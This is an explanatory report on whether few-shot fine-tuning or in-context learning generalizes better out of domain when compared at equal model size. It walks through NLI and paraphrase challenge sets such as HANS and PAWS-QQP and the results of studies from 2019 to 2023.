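# Out-of-domain generalization of few-shot fine-tuning and in-context learning, compared at equal model size

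## The two methods and what it means to test them out of domain

Fine-tuning and in-context learning are two ways to adapt a language model, a neural network trained to predict words in text, to a particular task. Both use labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside the model until it reproduces those answers. In-context learning leaves these numbers unchanged and puts the examples in the model's input, before the item that needs an answer. Researchers call either method few-shot when it uses between a couple and about a hundred examples.

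A model that does well on data resembling its examples may do badly on other kinds of data, and researchers have disagreed about whether few-shot fine-tuning or in-context learning does worse in this respect. Several 2022 studies found that in-context learning held up better. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most such comparisons had used a huge prompted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and a fine-tuned model hundreds of times smaller. When they ran both methods on the same models with the same number of examples, the advantage of in-context learning largely disappeared.

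Brown et al. (2020) gave an early reason to expect prompting to generalize better out of domain than fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, they argued that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities of that dataset, and that this risk grows with the model's capacity and the narrowness of the data. A few examples in a prompt give the model fewer such regularities to pick up. However, they had in mind fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and it is not obvious that the argument still applies when each method gets only sixteen.

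### Pretraining and the two kinds of model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside it, and pretraining is the long first stage that sets them. The model predicts words across billions of words of unlabelled text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right words more probable. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

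Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed BERT at Google. During training, 15% of the tokens are picked at random and most of those are hidden, and the network learns to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT is an encoder-only model, which means it takes in a whole text at once. It comes in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and RoBERTa is a later model of the same type. GPT-3 is a decoder-only model. It is trained to predict the next token, and each token can draw only on the tokens to its left. According to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), the field soon moved toward decoder-based models, which suit text generation.

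A decoder-only model can learn in context because it can continue a prompt, and it can also be fine-tuned. Encoder-only models, as far as Mosbach and colleagues knew, have no strong in-context abilities. Comparing the two methods on the same pretrained model therefore requires a decoder, but much of the evidence that fine-tuning generalizes badly comes from encoders.

### One sentence pair under each method

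In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, that is, implies that it is true. Here is a pair from MNLI, a large NLI dataset, with the label "entailment":

- Premise: At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11
- Hypothesis: The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11.

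In **vanilla fine-tuning** with BERT, the input is a special marker, the premise, a separator and the hypothesis. The network converts the opening marker into a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) that summarizes the pair. Fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicted words with a new one, a table of weights with one row per label. Multiplying the summary by each row gives a score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For two labels, the new layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. They start out random, so the first row has no connection to entailment until the model trains on the examples. Training updates the new layer and all the pretrained weights together.

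**Pattern-based fine-tuning.** This variant keeps the word-predicting layer and rephrases the task as predicting a word. A pattern turns the pair into text, and a verbalizer says which words stand for the labels. The minimal pattern that Mosbach and colleagues used is {premise} {hypothesis} ?, with Yes for entailment and No for its absence, so the model's input is:

```
At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. ?
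```

The correct next word is Yes. Training changes the weights throughout the model to raise the probability of Yes after this text, and of the correct word after each of the other examples. Since the model has already learned a good deal about Yes and No, this tends to work better than adding a randomly initialized layer when examples are scarce, but the advantage goes away when they are plentiful.

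Few-shot fine-tuning also involves far fewer weight updates than the classic recipe. Devlin and colleagues trained on MNLI's roughly 393,000 pairs for three passes in batches of 32, or about 37,000 updates. Mosbach and colleagues also used a batch size of 32 but made forty passes over their examples. With sixteen examples, each pass is a single batch, so the whole run is at most forty updates.

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*, is a way to fine-tune a model that trains far fewer numbers than updating every weight. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, B is 768 by 4 and A is 4 by 768, so together they hold 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many.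 B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. On the large version of RoBERTa, Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million weights instead of 355 million and averaged 89.0 over eight standard language tasks, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. LoRA still counts as fine-tuning because training changes the weights the model computes with, and it can be used with either a new layer or a pattern.

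**In-context learning.** Here the labelled examples, called demonstrations, go through the same pattern and verbalizer and then sit in the prompt, answers included. With one demonstration, also from MNLI, the input looks like this:

```
Met my first girlfriend that way. I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. ? No
At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. ?
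```

In-context learning changes no weights. The model continues the text of the prompt, and the demonstration affects the answer only by coming before it. The prompt has to fit into the context window, the longest input a model can take, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues typically fitted between 10 and 100 demonstrations into it. Mosbach and colleagues, whose models had the same window, found that 32 randomly chosen examples from RTE, another NLI dataset, did not fit. Their main comparison uses 16 examples.

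Pattern-based fine-tuning and in-context learning use the same rule to get a prediction. A decoder-only model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the evaluation compares only the probabilities of the two label words. Suppose the model gives Yes 1.2% and No 0.4%, with the other 98.4% spread over line breaks, articles and other tokens. Yes is more probable than No, so the prediction is "entailment", which is correct in this example. The rule always produces an answer, even if the model would never have generated either word on its own. This makes the two methods easy to compare, but it also means that a model with no grasp of the task still scores around half on a balanced two-way test.

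### The tasks and their challenge sets

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowdworkers a sentence from one of ten genres, such as telephone transcripts or travel guides, and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely correct given the first (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral), and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled RTE from a series of annual competitions on news and Wikipedia text. It has about 2,500 training pairs and only two labels, because it combines neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". Mosbach and colleagues dropped MNLI's neutral pairs to match RTE's two labels.

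The other task, paraphrase identification, is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has about 364,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicate or not. Mosbach and colleagues again used Yes and No as label words. Their paper pairs Yes with "not duplicate" and No with "duplicate", which is the reverse of what one would expect and may be a mistake in the write-up.

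Both tasks have an easy shortcut. In the Boston Center pair, every word of the hypothesis except "got" also occurs in the premise, and a model could label the pair correctly by noticing just that. A challenge set is a test whose author has arranged for a known shortcut to fail. For NLI, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote HANS, which targets what they named the lexical overlap heuristic: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. One item on which the heuristic fails is:

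- Premise: The doctors visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctors.

The correct label is "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues picked nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so a model cannot infer the label from the plausibility of the hypothesis alone. HANS also has items on which the heuristic succeeds, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" followed by "The actor advised the lawyer". The lexical overlap portion has 1,000 items from each of ten sentence templates, five that support the heuristic and five that contradict it. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will give that answer on all 10,000 items and score 50%. BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, came close to this pattern.

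An overall HANS score near 50% is therefore ambiguous. The model could be following the shortcut every time or guessing at random, and distinguishing the two requires separate scores for each kind of item.

PAWS-QQP does for paraphrases what HANS does for inference. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, took real Quora questions and swapped words of the same grammatical type, keeping results that a language model rated as fluent. Five people judged each pair, and pairs on which at least four agreed went into the dataset. A typical item:

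- Can a bad person become good?
- Can a good person become bad?

These are not paraphrases. QQP has few examples that would teach a model that questions with the same words can differ in meaning, because only 20% of its roughly 1,000 pairs that share exactly the same words are non-paraphrases.

Scores on these sets mean little without the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Mosbach and colleagues list these values:

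| Dataset | Task | Role in the comparison | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, neutral pairs removed | inference | source of examples | 51.2% |
| RTE | inference | source of examples | 52.7% |
| HANS | inference | challenge set | 50.0% |
| QQP | paraphrase | source of examples | 63.2% |
| PAWS-QQP | paraphrase | challenge set | 71.8% |

An accuracy of 60% is thus a modest success on HANS but a failure on PAWS-QQP, where always answering "not a paraphrase" would score twelve points higher. A model that answers "paraphrase" whenever the words overlap would score about 28% on PAWS-QQP, far below chance, while a model using the equivalent shortcut on HANS would score exactly at chance.

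### What counts as out of domain

Test data are in-domain if they come from the same dataset as the labelled examples, and out-of-domain if they come from a different dataset for the same task. For example, an out-of-domain test of in-context learning could use a prompt with sixteen labelled pairs from MNLI followed by a test item from HANS. The equivalent test of fine-tuning would train the model on the same sixteen pairs and then test it on HANS. HANS counts as out-of-domain here because it differs from the sixteen MNLI pairs, regardless of how much it differs from the pretraining text.

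Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the formal version. Write x for an input and y for its label. Any dataset has a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x) defines the task by determining which label a given input should get. In covariate shift, p(x) differs between the examples and the test while p(y | x) stays the same. HANS is an example, because its sentences about doctors and lawyers look nothing like government reports or phone calls, but "entails" means the same thing. In label shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, so the same x should get a different y.

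Real datasets do not always keep the two separate. The doctors' visit to the lawyer does not rule out the lawyer visiting the doctors, so that HANS item would be neutral under MNLI's original labels. A model whose MNLI examples include no neutral pairs has seen No used only for contradictions, but on HANS it must answer No whenever the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Mosbach and colleagues also tried merging neutral pairs into No and got very similar results, which suggests the mismatch did little harm.

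A natural way to measure how well a method copes is the generalization gap, the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score. It can mislead. Take two models with invented scores:

| | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 68% | 20 points |
| Model B | 61% | 58% | 3 points |

A is ten points more accurate than B out of domain, so anyone who had to label that data would choose A. B is much more robust when measured by the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, but its gap is small largely because its in-domain accuracy was low to begin with.

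Majority baselines are an extreme case. A model that always gives RTE's more common label scores 52.7% on RTE and 50.0% on HANS, a gap of only 2.7 points. One that calls every pair of questions "not duplicate" scores 63.2% on QQP and 71.8% on PAWS-QQP, a gap of −8.6 points, so it appears to generalize better than a model that loses no accuracy out of domain. A gap is worth interpreting only when both scores are above their baselines. Some researchers have replaced the gap with finer measures, such as effective robustness, which measures whether a model does better out of domain than expected from its in-domain score, or source drop and target drop, which measure the fall from two different starting points.

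### What matching the size controls

A comparison is size-matched when both methods start from the same pretrained model, or from models with the same number of parameters. Starting from the same model is the stronger condition because it also fixes the pretraining data and the architecture, so any remaining difference comes from the adaptation and the choices that go with it.

Matching parameter counts alone leaves other differences between models uncontrolled. Devlin and colleagues deliberately gave the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, with a nearly identical network apart from the direction of reading. After fine-tuning, BERT averaged 79.6 on their set of language tasks and GPT averaged 75.1. Since the models had the same size and adaptation method, the 4.5-point difference has to come from the reading direction and the pretraining.

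Mosbach and colleagues got the stronger kind of control by using OPT, a family of decoder-only models from Meta that Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) introduced in *OPT*. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The smallest has 12 layers and the 30-billion-parameter model has 48, but all share the same basic design and the same pretraining corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore compare the methods on one model and repeat the comparison at another size without changing the pretraining data.

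Comparisons between models of unequal size are useful too. A company that can prompt a 175-billion-parameter model over the internet, but has the hardware to fine-tune only a 350-million-parameter one, wants to know which of the two systems to trust. Mosbach and colleagues accept such results as valid for the particular models and object only to treating them as verdicts on the methods. Matching model sizes favors fine-tuning when the models are small. Brown and colleagues found that larger models gain more from demonstrations, so in-context learning barely works at 125 million parameters. Beating it there is weak evidence for fine-tuning, and comparisons at larger sizes are more informative.

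Matching model size also does not fix the number of examples, the wording of the prompt or the amount of computation, so these must be set separately. Mosbach and colleagues state their results as fine-tuning minus in-context learning, and the rest of this report does the same, in percentage points. For example, 64% for fine-tuning and 59% for in-context learning is +5, and a negative number means in-context learning did better.

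## 2019 to 2022: fine-tuned encoders and the shortcut of word overlap

Fine-tuning got its reputation for fragility between 2019 and 2022, and much of the evidence came from testing BERT and RoBERTa on HANS and other challenge sets. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this work, reports that BERT-base (110 million parameters) loses more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-domain tests. It attributes the problem to skewed training data, model size, the pretraining objective and the length of fine-tuning. The HANS results from these years show the effects of all four factors, not only size.

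### BERT on HANS in 2019

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI, and it reached 84% on the MNLI test set. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the model scored 95% on items where the shortcut gives the correct answer and 16% on items where it gives the wrong one.

The 16% is an average over five sentence templates. BERT got 39% on sentences with a conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists"). It got 0% on items that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, and 0% on passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers").

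HANS also has two parts that test narrower versions of the shortcut. In the subsequence part, the hypothesis is a series of consecutive words from the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not entail it. In the constituent part, those words also form a complete grammatical unit, as with "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". On examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 4% in the subsequence part and 16% in the constituent part.

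The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with similar accuracy when the correct answer was "entailment" (75%) and "non-entailment" (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues also tested three older networks trained on MNLI without pretraining. These did worse than BERT, scoring 1% or 2% on the lexical overlap items where the shortcut fails.

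### How MNLI rewards the shortcut

Du and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend to write an entailed hypothesis by removing words from the premise, so high word overlap is correlated with entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not, so the shortcut of predicting entailment is right for 89% of them.

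The shortcut causes very few errors on the training pairs. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702, so getting all of them wrong lowers training accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

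BERT seems to have had the syntactic information it needed. McCoy and colleagues point out that it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object, yet it scored 0% when HANS swapped the two. They added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of MNLI's size, and fine-tuned BERT again to see whether different data would help. It then scored 100% on all three parts of HANS, whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4%, from 84.1%).

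Some of that gain came from memorizing templates. Without the subject-object swaps in the added data, BERT still got every swapped item right, but without the passives that do entail their hypotheses, it got none of those right. The experiment shows that BERT's failure in 2019 came in large part from MNLI, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning as a method.

### Few-shot fine-tuning in 2021

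A small sample contains fewer accidental regularities, so few-shot fine-tuning might have avoided the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, using pattern-based fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. The pattern puts a question mark and a hidden word between the premise and the hypothesis, and the model fills in Yes, Maybe or No for MNLI's three labels. On HANS, Maybe and No both count as "non-entailment". They trained on 16 to 512 examples per label (48 to 1,536 in total for MNLI), with five random draws at each size.

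The model can also answer before any training, since the pattern alone produces a prediction. Researchers call this zero-shot use. The median scores, with HANS averaged over all its parts, were:

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Pattern-based fine-tuning, 1,536 examples | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| Vanilla fine-tuning, 1,536 examples | 81.4% | 52.6% |

Chance accuracy is about 33% on MNLI, which has three labels, and 50% on HANS, so the untrained model was well above chance on both. Training added 33 points on MNLI but removed most of the model's lead over chance on HANS. HANS accuracy fell gradually as the number of training examples grew, most steeply on the lexical overlap cases. In those cases, accuracy fell below 10% where the shortcut fails and rose to 100% where it works. RoBERTa-base and both sizes of BERT also declined on HANS, from between 55%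 and 58% to 50%.

More examples also mean more weight updates, and either could have lowered accuracy on HANS. Utama and colleagues separated the two by holding the examples fixed and varying the number of passes over them. Accuracy on HANS items that contradict the shortcut fell in the first passes and then stayed flat. In batches of eight, one pass over 1,536 examples takes 192 updates, the same as sixteen passes over 96 examples. After 192 updates, the model trained on 96 examples did better on HANS than the one trained on 1,536. They concluded that the number of examples matters more than the number of updates.

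They also found a partial remedy, which was to penalize the model for moving away from its pretrained weights. Training then minimizes

α · L + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L is the ordinary training error, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α rises during training so that the ordinary error gradually takes over. With 1,536 examples this brought HANS back up to 60.2% and cost 1.6 points on MNLI. Some of what the model loses is therefore ability it had before fine-tuning, and the loss is avoidable.

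This is an early size-matched comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, since the same RoBERTa-large answers the same pattern with and without fine-tuning. It scores 7.8 points higher on HANS without fine-tuning. However, the zero-shot prompt contained no demonstrations, so the result does not measure in-context learning, and the zero-shot model's 51% on MNLI makes it of little use for the task itself.

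### More data, longer training and larger models in 2022

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about fine-tuning, partly from experiments with the same model, RoBERTa-large. They used standard fine-tuning on all of MNLI and compared models after one pass over the data and after six. The figures below are medians of six runs, except in the last column, which averages the two columns before it to approximate overall accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

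| Model | Passes | MNLI | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
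| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

MNLI accuracy barely reflects how much a model relies on word overlap. Between one and six passes over the training data, RoBERTa-base gained 1.2 points on MNLI but 67 points on the items where that shortcut fails.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the "wrong" column from the "right" column, which overstates BERT-base's improvement. Its difference shrinks from 93.7 points to 18.5, but much of the change comes from BERT-base getting worse where the shortcut works, from 97.3% down to 62.0%, and its average stays close to chance. It stopped following the shortcut consistently without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa-base, by contrast, kept its 98% where the shortcut works and improved on the other items.

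RoBERTa-large scores below 10% on the difficult items in one study and 92% in the other, most likely because the amount of training data differs. A random draw of 1,536 MNLI pairs contains on average about eight full-overlap pairs that support the shortcut and one that contradicts it. The full training set contains all 261 of these exceptions, and six passes train the model on each of them six times. Training longer on a small sample adds no new exceptions, which fits the flat curves that Utama and colleagues saw when they trained for longer. The two studies also differ in method (a pattern in one, a new layer in the other), so the comparison is not exact.

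Only 0.6% of MNLI's pairs have full overlap, so most draws of 16 examples, the number Mosbach and colleagues later used, contain none. If a model learns the shortcut from so few examples, it must learn it from pairs with partial overlap, such as the Boston Center pair. Mosbach and colleagues then varied the number of examples for the OPT models too.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models do better because of an advantage they already have before fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 new Wikipedia sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predict the words in each. RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8% on the most probable fifth of sentences and by 33% on the least probable fifth. For BERT the figures were 4% and 15%. Larger models are better mainly at rare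 material, which includes MNLI's exceptions to the shortcut. This evidence is suggestive, but it is a correlation across a handful of models.

The good results did not extend to paraphrase detection. After six epochs of fine-tuning on QQP, the best model in the study, ELECTRA-large, had 56.6% accuracy on PAWS-QQP, 15 points less than it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Bandel and colleagues did most of their work two years before they published it, so their models and training lengths are typical of about 2020.

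### Full-data results for newer models in 2023

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) objected that robustness research still relied on BERT-base, a model from 2018. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on full training sets and tested them on many out-of-domain and challenge sets.

On the lexical overlap part of HANS, DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder-only Microsoft model with 184 million parameters, scored 98.48%. T5-11B, a Google model with 11.3 billion parameters, scored 98.95%. Half of the items contradict the shortcut, so DeBERTa-v3-base must have scored at least about 97% on those items, where BERT had scored 16% four years earlier.

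The DeBERTa score comes from training on MNLI and the T5 score from training on SNLI, an older NLI corpus. For each pair of training and test sets, Gupta and colleagues list only the model whose out-of-domain score most exceeds its in-domain score, so their table has no HANS result for T5-11B trained on MNLI. They also report the best score on this part of HANS among all models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy, 98.9%. DeBERTa-v3-base scored within half a point of that with about a sixtieth of T5-11B's parameters.

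Parameter count alone therefore does not determine whether a fine-tuned model relies on word overlap. In the 2022 figures, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.4% after six passes, against 75.3% for BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters. The larger model did better every time within a single family, but differences in pretraining and architecture between families can outweigh a large difference in size. Comparing a prompted GPT-3 with DeBERTa instead of BERT-base would give a very different result on HANS.

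Larger models and newer pretraining did not fix every failure. The best scores on the constituent and subsequence parts of HANS were only 71.2% and 70.3%, and the best on PAWS-QQP was 50.9%, far below the majority baseline. Changing the training data helped more in some cases. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowdworkers built with a language model. T5-11B then scored 97.8% on the subsequence part of HANS and 79.1% on the constituent part, although its in-domain accuracy was only 78.3%.

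They also gave Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, eight demonstrations in its prompt. It scored about 60% in-domain and 58.9% on lexical overlap. Its generalization gap was under a percentage point, smaller than almost all the gaps after fine-tuning, but it was 40 points less accurate on HANS than DeBERTa, which was trained on all of MNLI.

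## 2022: GPT-3 with 16 examples against fully trained BERT and RoBERTa

Mosbach and colleagues trace the view that in-context learning generalizes better to two studies from 2022. One of them, *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues), compared GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, with encoders fine-tuned on entire datasets. GPT-3 lost less accuracy than the encoders on every kind of out-of-domain test, but on HANS it was no more accurate than RoBERTa. GPT-3 and the encoders also differed in so many ways that the results cannot show what the adaptation method contributed.

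### Design

Si and colleagues expected prompting to degrade less out of domain because it doesn't change the pretrained weights. They tested three kinds of change: new subject matter (the MRQA collection), small edits to the text (AdvGLUE and Contrast Sets), and shortcuts that stop working (HANS and PAWS). They drew GPT-3's demonstrations at random from the fine-tuned models' training data, using eight for MRQA and sixteen for the other tests.

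"GPT-3" here means code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model also known as Codex or GPT-3.5. Si and colleagues chose it because it had the highest accuracy on most datasets in their preliminary tests. They do not give its size, which OpenAI has not published.

For HANS and PAWS, the fine-tuned models were BERT-large (340 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (354 million). Their scores exactly match those in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), so Si and colleagues probably took them from there. Tu and colleagues trained on all of MNLI (393,000 pairs) or QQP (364,000 pairs) for twenty passes, kept the checkpoint with the best in-domain score, and averaged five runs.

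The table below gives the main results. MRQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct answer, and the others are accuracies. The last column is the fine-tuning score minus the in-context learning score on the out-of-domain test.

| Out-of-domain test | RoBERTa, in-domain | RoBERTa, out-of-domain | GPT-3, in-domain | GPT-3, out-of-domain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
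| HANS | 89.1 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 75.3 | +1.8 |
| PAWS | 89.0 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 | −34.2 |
| MRQA | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 | −15.1 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 | −17.6 |
| Contrast Sets (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 | −8.9 |

### HANS: a smaller gap but no higher accuracy

Si and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 was more accurate on the out-of-domain tests even where it was slightly worse in-domain. On HANS, GPT-3 did beat BERT, which scored 71.4%, but RoBERTa beat GPT-3 by 1.8 points. RoBERTa's five runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so it and GPT-3 were about level.

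The generalization gap was 12.0 points for RoBERTa and 2.3 for GPT-3. GPT-3's gap was smaller because it scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI. If GPT-3 had matched RoBERTa on MNLI with its HANS score unchanged, its gap would have been 13.8 points, larger than RoBERTa's.

GPT-3's average on HANS also hides large differences between the three parts of the test:

| Part of HANS | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Average |
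|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% | 68.9% |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% | 64.7% |

GPT-3 shows no sign of the shortcut on lexical overlap. With sixteen examples it scored 92.4%, slightly above what Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large reached after one pass over all of MNLI. But on the constituent part, GPT-3 answered "entailment" on most of the items where that is wrong. Si and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from pretraining. The demonstrations are an unlikely source, since most random draws of sixteen MNLI pairs contain no pair with full overlap.

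Mosbach and colleagues later compared GPT-3's 75.3% with their own results for OPT, but they tested OPT only on the lexical overlap part, where GPT-3 scored 92.4%.

### PAWS: a large difference, close to the baseline

The 34-point difference on PAWS is too large to be noise, even though RoBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. But it is due more to the encoders doing badly than to GPT-3 doing well.

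Si and colleagues call the test set only "PAWS", but their fine-tuned scores match those of Tu and colleagues, who used the 677 pairs of PAWS-QQP. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8% on those pairs. If GPT-3 answered the same pairs, its 73.7% is 1.9 points better, or about 13 pairs. The standard error on a test of this size is nearly as large, at 1.7 points.

GPT-3 did not necessarily give the same answer to every PAWS pair. It used both labels on QQP, where it scored 83.5%, twenty points above that dataset's baseline. On PAWS, it clearly avoided RoBERTa's error of labeling too many pairs as paraphrases. RoBERTa scored 39.5%, not far above the 28% that a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. It is much less clear from GPT-3's PAWS score whether it could distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

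An extra experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence. Si and colleagues reran the test with four demonstrations and with two older OpenAI models:

| Model | Examples | QQP | PAWS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2% | 80.5% | −2.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5% | 73.7% | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion parameters) | 16 | 72.4% | 42.4% | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion parameters) | 16 | 40.1% | 32.1% | 8.0 |
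| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 364,000 | 89.0% | 39.5% | 49.5 |

With four demonstrations, code-davinci-002 scored almost nine points above the baseline, which is hard to explain without some grasp of word order. Increasing the number of demonstrations from four to sixteen raised its QQP score by 5.3 points and lowered its PAWS score by 6.8. Utama and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on more MNLI pairs, so prompts may also be able to teach a shortcut. However, Si and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across different samples of demonstrations, and an unlucky sample could also produce a drop of this size.

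The result for text-davinci-001 is the strongest evidence against the idea that prompting itself made the difference. With 175 billion parameters and the same number of demonstrations as code-davinci-002, it scored 42.4% on PAWS, only three points more than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Something in the training of code-davinci-002 accounts for its 31-point lead over text-davinci-001. The smallest model, text-curie-001, has a smaller gap between the two datasets than code-davinci-002 with sixteen demonstrations, but only because its accuracy is far below the majority baseline on both.

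Fine-tuning's failure on PAWS also depends heavily on the training data, because QQP has so few pairs that use the same words but aren't paraphrases (Tu and colleagues counted 247). When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each challenge set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, which a program generated from a few templates, but they struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2 in HANS) and more complex, so a few hundred examples are probably too few to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP, fine-tuned BERT went from 33% to 85% on PAWS without losing accuracy on QQP. That is higher than any of the GPT-3 scores, but this BERT had trained on the same kind of pairs as those in the test.

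### New subject matter and edited text

MRQA contains twelve reading comprehension datasets, each with questions about passages. Systems train on six of them, including SQuAD (Wikipedia) and NewsQA, and are tested on the other six, including BioASQ (biomedicine) and TextbookQA. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on all six source datasets, dropped from 81.6 on those datasets to 62.1 on the target datasets. The best supervised result on the target datasets was 71.7, from Google's T5 after prompt tuning on SQuAD alone. Prompt tuning trains a short prefix to the input and leaves the model's weights frozen.

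GPT-3 scored 79.8 on the source datasets and 77.2 on the target datasets with the same eight source demonstrations. Si and colleagues replaced these with eight examples from each target dataset and got 77.2 again. The tie looks like an error, because the six individual scores with source demonstrations average 77.9. Either way, demonstrations from the target datasets gave no advantage on average. On RACE, one of the target datasets, they lowered the score from 69.0 to 65.4.

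Si and colleagues' explanation is that the demonstrations do more to specify the task than to show the model what kind of text it will see. If so, and if the source of the demonstrations does not matter, GPT-3's generalization gap mostly reflects how much harder one group of test sets is than the other. RoBERTa's gap also includes whatever the model lost by specializing in its training data.

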